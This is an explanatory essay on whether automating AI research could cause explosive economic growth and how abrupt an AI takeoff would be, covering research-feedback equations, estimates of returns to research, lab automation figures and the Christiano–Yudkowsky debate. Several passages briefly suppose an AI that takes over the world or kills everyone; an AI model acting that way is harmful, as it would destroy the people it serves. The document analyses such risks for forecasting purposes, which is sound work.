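*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) notes that treating AI and labour as perfect substitutes requires an elasticity of substitution far above existing estimates. Those estimates come from machines that could do only some tasks, so they don't rule out perfect substitution, but they do mean that Agent World describes a hypothetical technology. Sytsma presents Agent World as an upper bound that also assumes safe AI and a smooth transition.

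In GATE, a model that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, AI can do only some tasks at first. The share it can do rises with the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Users choose how much computing power full automation would require, and the model calculates how much the economy would invest in chips, other equipment and research, given the expected returns. The model accounts for bottlenecks by treating tasks as complements and making very rapid investment costly, so any fast growth it produces occurs despite them.

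The result depends mainly on the assumption that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. If this takes relatively little computing power, AI removes the weak links early, and the prospect of high returns attracts even more investment. If it takes a lot, growth stays ordinary for longer. RAND's model estimates how many AI workers an economy could afford once they exist, and GATE estimates how soon AI could learn each kind of work. Neither model can establish how much computing power it would take to replace an electrician or a nurse, or whether a lack of computing power is what keeps those jobs from being automated.

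## Feedback from AI that does AI research

AI might learn to do AI research, and automating that job could change how soon AI learns all the others. In this research feedback loop, better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. The loop could run fastest through software, because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on factories that take years to build. Some researchers think the loop could compress years of progress into months. Others expect the growing difficulty of finding improvements, or a shortage of computing power, to offset most of the extra research effort.

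### The research feedback equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Without its constant, it reads

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, λ is the payoff from extra effort. It is usually below 1, since people who do research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The rising difficulty of finding improvements, which they call φ, is β here. Dividing both sides by A gives

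growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E, as Ord (2026) does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress then accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one.

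Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.61, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, which makes software improve about 31% faster. A tenfold speed-up takes about 8.5 doublings, by which point the software is about 370 times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about nine months, and progress is ten times as fast after 3.8 years. If λ − β is −0.2 instead, each doubling slows growth by about 13%, and the tenth doubling takes three and a half years if the first again takes one.

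Full automation would also cause a large one-off jump in E. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They assume that AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers. If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold rise in effort makes progress about 32 times as fast, whatever β is. So even a feedback loop that slows with each improvement could start with a period of much faster progress.

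### Measuring the returns

Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio. If software improves at a steady rate for years while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

Both rates are logarithmic, so a tripling within a year counts as ln 3.

The usual source for language models is a study by Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Software efficiency therefore rose nearly threefold a year. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT. Rounding the software gain to threefold, the returns are ln 3 / ln 2.3, or about 1.3.

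But AI research also uses chips for experiments, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If effort grew at that rate, the returns would be 0.92, and the loop would fade. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers and concludes that the loop is probably strong enough to accelerate progress.

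*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a new estimate alongside earlier ones by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Data | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
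| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software (Forethought) | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but four of the six ranges also include values below it. All of them are far above the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole American economy. This is why a loop confined to AI software might sustain itself even though research in general does not.

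The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that with returns of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the simple equation with λ at 1, the time this takes depends heavily on the starting pace. If software efficiency is tripling every year when the loop begins, the tenfold speed-up takes between 1.7 and 4.9 years. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest recent estimate for all the steps of building a model, it takes between 0.8 and 2.3 years. A lower λ would lengthen all of these times.

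### Efficiency and capability

The equation measures research labor by headcount, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

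A laboratory needs both. If efficiency improves and capability doesn't, AI researchers become abundant but people remain the weak link. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, research effort can't exceed

human research effort × (1/(1−α))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61. With half the tasks automated, unlimited AI labour raises effort about sixfold, and with three-quarters automated, about 35-fold. Once effort reaches that ceiling, E no longer rises in proportion to A, and growth slows unless AI takes over further tasks fast enough. If capability improves and efficiency doesn't, the laboratory spreads the same number of AI workers over more tasks, and total effort soon stops rising.

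To measure efficiency, Tadepalli relies mainly on how fast the price of running openly available models has fallen, holding fixed their score on a graduate-level science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the computing power needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Pooling this with three estimates based on training gives the returns of 1.07 in the table.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for an estimated 46% of its growth. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The method assumes that length is what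 makes a task hard for AI, and that the lengths in METR's collection of software and research tasks match those in a laboratory's real work. A task such as choosing which research direction to pursue may fit neither assumption.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of them, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it isn't a probability that the loop will take off. The finding about efficiency is more robust. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

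AI's capabilities can also be narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that AI will get much better at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making training code run faster, without improving as much at the messier work that most of the economy needs. AI could then speed up AI research while barely changing national productivity. The gains might still spread to other work, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

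### Computing power for experiments and training

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its products.

Experiments change the exponent in the equation. Suppose effort combines research labour and experimental computing, and that labour has a share s of the weight. With computing power fixed,

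growth rate of A ∝ A^(sλ−β)

In the accelerating case, where λ is 1 and β is 0.61, labour's share now has to exceed 61% for progress to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share is also about a third, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 17% instead of raising it by 31%.

That calculation treats labour and experiments as partly interchangeable. If they are strong complements, the exponent falls towards −β as AI labour becomes plentiful. If AI researchers can learn enough from fewer or smaller experiments, computing power matters less. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and experiments substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion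 if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much. Laboratories can already predict some results from very small experiments, but others may appear only at full scale.

A fixed supply of chips for training could be an even tighter limit. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without specific improvements, and estimated how much compute each would save at the frontier. They could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any size contributed only about 2.6. If only the latter counted, dividing that gain by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would give returns of about 0.1.

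This may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods suited to large training runs because their training runs kept getting larger. With a fixed supply of chips, developers would have looked for different improvements, though nobody knows how many of those exist.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

The equation implies that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before they can build on it. AI research has similar limits. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and a million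 AI researchers still have to avoid repeating one another's work.

In the equation, this puts a ceiling on the useful part of E. Laboratories can raise the ceiling with faster chips and better ways to coordinate AI agents. If the ceiling rises as quickly as the number of AI researchers, the simple equation still holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later. If it rises more slowly than technology in general, automation may make growth faster without making it keep accelerating. Researchers have hardly begun to test which case is right. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. However, copies also tend to make the same mistakes.

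Retraining adds a delay, because an improvement in training methods doesn't raise research effort until someone has trained a new model with it. E therefore depends on the value of A some months earlier. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the accelerating case, if the first doubling takes a year, the seventh would take only 2.4 months without this delay. If each doubling needs a new model that takes three months to train, the rate of progress levels off at four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth.

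Each generation might instead bring a larger improvement than the last, so growth could keep accelerating. But Ord proves that A can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related speed limit. If each small gain leads to a gain 1.5 times as large one development cycle later, and a cycle takes six months, the gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime.

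Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training, or by using more efficient methods to train models faster. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either approach can help.

### Data and the limits of software

A shortage of data would weaken the link between A and E, because better training methods help less when a model has nothing new to learn from. On current trends, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. But in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, since a computer can check the answers. AI research may suit this method too, because an AI agent can change some code and see whether the next model trains faster. Biology suits it less, because experiments are slow and expensive.

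Software may also approach a point where little is left to improve. If a piece of code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed. The parts of training that improve slowly can also limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easiest to test and then stalls on the rest.

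Near a limit, β in effect keeps rising until it exceeds λ, and the feedback loop fades. Burtsev shows that this must happen eventually within any fixed approach to AI, although a new kind of model could move the limit further away. In practice, the outcome depends on how much room is left. The tenfold speed-up in the accelerating case requires software to become 370 times as efficient. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. The required gain therefore has a precedent, but developers have already made the easiest improvements, and they were adding chips throughout those years.

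### Links to the wider economy

If AI raises output, computing power soon grows too, because the economy can afford more chips, which run more AI workers and train better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, combines this economic feedback with the feedback among fields of research. For example, better software helps chip designers, whose better chips then help software researchers. Growth becomes explosive, in the same strict mathematical sense as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, when the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

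Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating only 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has the largest effect, about ten times that of automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to research have historically diminished much less for chips than elsewhere. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

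The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues calculate the threshold by assuming an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks, so the tasks that only people can do never become bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that machines took over about a third of the remaining human tasks in American business between 2000 and 2023, yet growth did not surge. AI might differ because it can do research as well as production, but the comparison is a reason to distrust the 13% threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive with bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough, but there is no good evidence yet on whether it will. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to change dramatically.

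Forethought's earlier *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the software loop by itself has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, compared with about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and about 80% for one through making more chips. The two loops more likely to sustain acceleration depend on building physical things, which takes longer.

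A smaller version of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies. Their revenue has been growing about threefold a year and helps to pay for chips. Investors still fund most of their spending, so it depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue. Local opposition can also slow the loop. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

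### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration in terms a laboratory could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises the best model's score by about 4.5 points. If the returns to research are 1, as they assume, the next doubling comes sooner only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort. Each point must therefore raise effort by at least about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

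To see how close the laboratories are, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points gained since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

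The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research, so doubling staff productivity doesn't double research effort.

But the threshold is equally uncertain. If the returns to research were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and a 9% gain would just exceed it. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the gain was probably larger at the end of the period than at the start. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues say that current gains fall short but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

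Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with an excellent record gave it an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could take over the research and still run into diminishing returns.

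### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To calculate these shares, the company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far Claude had automated it. It published the totals but not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so nobody outside the company can check the totals.

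If AI leads 26% of the work, people have to do the other 74%, and the mix of tasks can't change, then freeing staff from the automated part raises research output by at most 35%. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, output could reach at most about 2.2 times its original level. This arithmetic would lead one to expect no sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic says it has not found one.

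The company's other figures look more dramatic. Claude's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, and each engineer now merges about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of finished work, as Demirer and colleagues found when they followed software through to release. A better sign of research ability is how well Claude chooses what to do next in a project. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This kind of judgement is one of the things people might otherwise have to keep supplying.

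OpenAI's results on research tasks are mixed. GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve, though they may need hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues say that in published tests from both companies, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but often fail at complicated debugging. A model optimising a program has a score to improve at every step, but it may have few clues to the cause of a bug in a large training system.

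In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much the company values AI labour, but it measures research spending, not the resulting progress. All of these figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the models they are rating. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also propose a randomised trial that gives some research teams a more capable model than others, which would directly measure how much each gain in capability adds to research.

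## Whether gains would arrive in abrupt jumps

If AI speeds up its own development, the gains might still build up gradually, with each year's change somewhat larger than the last. Or the world might look much as it does today until a single system transforms it within months. Researchers call AI's rise from minor to overwhelming influence a takeoff, and they disagree about how abrupt it would be. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Economic arguments mostly use a later definition based on growth.

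### Capability, output and position

A jump in what a technology can do may have little economic effect. The nineteenth-century steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As Grace recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), its owners never filled its cargo holds, lost money on it for years and sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. Apparently no one built a larger ship for forty years.

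Because of weak links, even a huge advance can also have little effect on the growth figures. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper, the same basket costs 55% of what it did before. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50%. The second technology is far more powerful, but the two would look almost the same in the national accounts.

Output can jump without any new capability, for instance if a country lifts a long-standing ban on driverless lorries. A project's position also depends on its rivals' capabilities. If a breakthrough reaches every developer within weeks, capability jumps but the ranking stays the same. Even in a field that improves smoothly, a slightly better product can take most of the leader's customers. Abrupt technical progress is therefore weak evidence about whether one project could outpace everyone else.

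### A test based on growth

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. If annual growth runs at 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and then 100%, the takeoff is slow, because output more than doubles in the first four years. If growth instead runs at 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100%, the takeoff is fast, because output rises by only 52% before the one-year doubling. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later checked this definition against history.

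"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name, because doubling economic output in four years requires growth of 19% a year, faster than in China's best years. Christiano also expects AI to transform the world earlier than people who predict a fast takeoff do, because weaker systems would already have large effects. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the model it describes, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them.

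Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled within a period four times as long. There were apparently two, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. By this standard, even the Industrial Revolution was slow. But the oldest estimates are thousands of years apart, so they are weak evidence of how sudden those changes felt at the time.

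Smooth progress in AI can still fail the test. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year while human output stays at 1. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference.

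More generally, if AI output is multiplied by g each year and g is above 2, the first one-year doubling starts when

AI output = human output / (g − 2)

If AI output grows fivefold a year, the takeoff starts when AI produces only a third as much as people do. The economy has then grown by only a third in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast even though AI output stayed on its trend. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, the economy almost triples in the four years before the takeoff.

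This calculation comes from a reply in the online discussion *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano. He had given fast takeoff a 30% chance and now put it at 40% to 50%, nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He gave less than a 10% chance to AI leaping from minor to overwhelming importance with almost nothing in between. He expected complementarity between people and AI, and the time needed to build computers, to make takeoff slower than in the simple calculation. Heavy use of AI in AI research would make it faster, since AI doing the work of millions of people, rather than billions, could already speed up that small field.

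### Whether a useful forerunner comes first

Christiano argues that change will be gradual because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and would have almost as large an effect. Before anyone has AI that could take over the world, someone should have AI that could make enormous profits. Six months before the more powerful system was trained, an investor could have spent half as much to train one that was merely transformative. He also expects AI to overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it is working at roughly their pace. The next doubling of its abilities would then take something like a year, and he sees no reason for it to take seconds.

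Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI will exist first, but thinks gains could still arrive abruptly. He thinks the worse version may come only hours or days earlier, or may fall short of a threshold and do almost nothing useful. For example, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin appeared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces his side of the dispute back to a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson.

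Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a pile of uranium releases 0.999 others on average, a reaction that starts with one neutron produces about 1,000 in total and then dies out. If each releases 1.001, there are about 22,000 neutrons after ten thousand generations, and the number keeps rising. A tiny difference between two piles therefore determines which one works as a reactor. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold when AI becomes good enough to improve itself.

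The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction depends on how long a generation lasts. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, so even 0.1% growth per generation compounds quickly. If each six-month cycle of AI development improved the next by 0.1%, the pace of progress would take about 350 years to double. A threshold in the research feedback loop would produce an abrupt change only if AI passed it by a wide margin or each cycle became very short.

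Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have nearly the same design as ours, but chimpanzees have less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He infers that a small change in a mind's design can produce many abilities at once. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things or doing science, whereas developers try to make each AI system as useful as possible, so they should find the useful intermediate versions. Yudkowsky agrees that the processes differ but denies that this guarantees such versions exist.

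*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* narrows the disagreement to whether existing kinds of AI will keep improving along their current path or a new kind will appear that improves much more steeply. Christiano's argument is stronger in the first case. It also depends on a crowded field. He thinks DeepMind's sudden success at the board game Go came partly from spending far more than anyone had before, which would be hard to repeat in an industry that has already invested trillions of dollars.

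The two also disagree about what growth statistics would show beforehand. Yudkowsky expects laws and institutions to block most of the gains from intermediate AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months, and AI can't double the housing stock where building is illegal. He therefore expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, so years of ordinary GDP figures wouldn't reassure him.

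### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky can each name examples that support their view, so it helps to know how often technologies have jumped. The most systematic study of this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020. They measured a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, achieved in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

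The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. Many of these were in sparse or erratic data, which made it hard to tell what the earlier trend had been. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke with the earlier trend. About a third of the trends contained at least one such break. That share is more likely to overstate than understate how common such breaks are in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped.

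Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Grace lists several possible reasons. Nuclear fission was a new source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 prices to build one. The bombs had an immense effect on military power, but it isn't clear that they made explosive force any cheaper.

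Ordinary progress in aircraft produced a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, in about 16 hours and at around four times the record speed by sea. Measured by the speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic, the jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aircraft had been improving all along, but they couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 was about as fast as the record liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Because aircraft didn't have that range until 1919, sixteen years of gains in their speed entered the record all at once.

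Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missiles in 1957. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Someone who watched only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning.

The jumps were concentrated in features such as ship size and building height, which matter less than how well a product serves its purpose. Trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others. This supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on measures people are working hard to improve. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump equal to ten years of progress. But of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the time of such a change, so a jump may be a sign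 of faster progress to come.

### Growth as a series of modes

The whole economy might jump even if single technologies rarely do. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled estimates of world output over two million years as three periods of roughly steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and it increased by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings, during each period.

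If the pattern continued, a fourth mode would bring a very abrupt change by modern standards. World output growing 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, and a hundredfold speed-up would cut that to about nine weeks. Hanson says the data "weakly" suggest that such a mode could appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

Three modes provide only two transitions, which is very little to extrapolate from. If the next speed-up were tenfold, output would double in just under two years; if it were a thousandfold, in about a week. The number of modes is also uncertain, because Hanson found that a simple sum of four exponential curves fitted the data as well as his combination of three. The early data are poor too. His series relies mainly on figures compiled by the economist Brad De Long, according to Open Philanthropy, a funder that has published its own study of long-run growth.

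Growth might also have accelerated continuously, with no separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* treats continuous acceleration and separate modes as possible explanations for the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution. A continuous process would give more warning. Hanson's results also suggest that a new mode can arrive gradually. He found that the Industrial Revolution was a smoother transition than the arrival of farming because industry complemented farming, while farming replaced hunting.

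A weaker argument needs no theory of modes. Growth has sped up greatly over history, and nobody fully understands why, or why it has been roughly constant since 1900. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* includes this as a reason to give explosive growth some probability. It is a fair reason not to rule out another speed-up, but it can't show whether AI would cause one or how quickly it would come.

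### Smooth and sudden progress in recent AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began rising faster in 2024 and has risen fairly steadily since, with no obvious break. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put the pace at about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before April 2024. The best score went from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

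Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, have risen sharply within months. People can solve all of the puzzles, but the best AI model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. These results are comparable because each model used the foundation's standard software for connecting to the test. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so part of an apparent jump in ability can come from the software used with a model.

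The ARC scores look less erratic when treated as success rates and converted to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose about 86-fold between March and late July and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. That is extremely fast, but there is no sign of a sudden change in pace. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, however.

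The index is not conclusive evidence of smooth progress either, because combining many tests averages out sudden gains on any one of them. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, which sets a very high bar in a field that moves this fast. A ten-year jump would now require about 150 extra points at once, more than three times the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A two-year jump would fall well below that threshold but could still matter enormously to businesses and governments.

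Programming has so far developed much as Christiano predicted in 2021. He expected poor coding assistants to give way to slightly better ones, and the assistants to speed up programming considerably before any takeoff. Demirer and colleagues found this sort of progression in AI's effect on software releases. Yudkowsky's most confident predictions concern AI far beyond human ability, so steady progress up to now doesn't refute them. The lack of a visible effect on world growth doesn't support them either, because, as a comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* points out, capabilities can advance slowly without much economic effect.

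### Thresholds in tests and in paid work

A test score can jump while the underlying skill improves steadily, because many tasks count as solved only if every step is right. In the table, an AI system attempts a task of 100 steps, and its chance of a mistake at any one step halves from each row to the next.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps correctly | Mistakes to correct, on average |
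|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 2.5% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 1.25% | 28% | 1.25 |
| 0.63% | 53% | 0.63 |
| 0.31% | 73% | 0.31 |

The first halving hardly changes the score, but the next three raise it from under 1% to over 50%. The last column shows that the same progress makes checking the work steadily easier.

As AI improves, its value in paid work can rise gradually or jump. Translators who correct machine drafts and programmers who review AI-written code benefit from each reduction in errors. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude could manage much longer tasks when users were there to correct it. The jump is much sharper for driverless taxis, because the company saves no drivers' wages until the cars can run without safety drivers, and then it saves all of them.

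The economic gain depends on what a machine costs when it becomes good enough to do the job. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the switch itself adds nothing, because the machine then costs the same as a person. But suppose a person does a job for $50 an hour, and the price of an AI system that could do it has fallen over several years to $2 an hour. The falling price saves the employer nothing while the system can't be trusted to work alone. Once it becomes reliable enough, the employer immediately saves $48 an hour.

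Jobs have different thresholds, so sudden changes in single occupations could still add up to a smooth change across the economy. Overall productivity would jump only if many jobs passed their thresholds together, which might happen if they all depended on one missing ability, such as working reliably for weeks without supervision. This is an economic version of Yudkowsky's argument about human intelligence. Such a jump is plausible for office work done on a computer, but less so for nursing or construction, where automation also requires capable robots.

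### How adoption could smooth a jump or create one

Slow adoption can turn a sudden technical advance into moderate growth. If a new system could raise output by 50% once everyone used it, and adoption took ten years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth. If adoption took two years, it would add 22 points. Most past technologies took closer to ten years than two.

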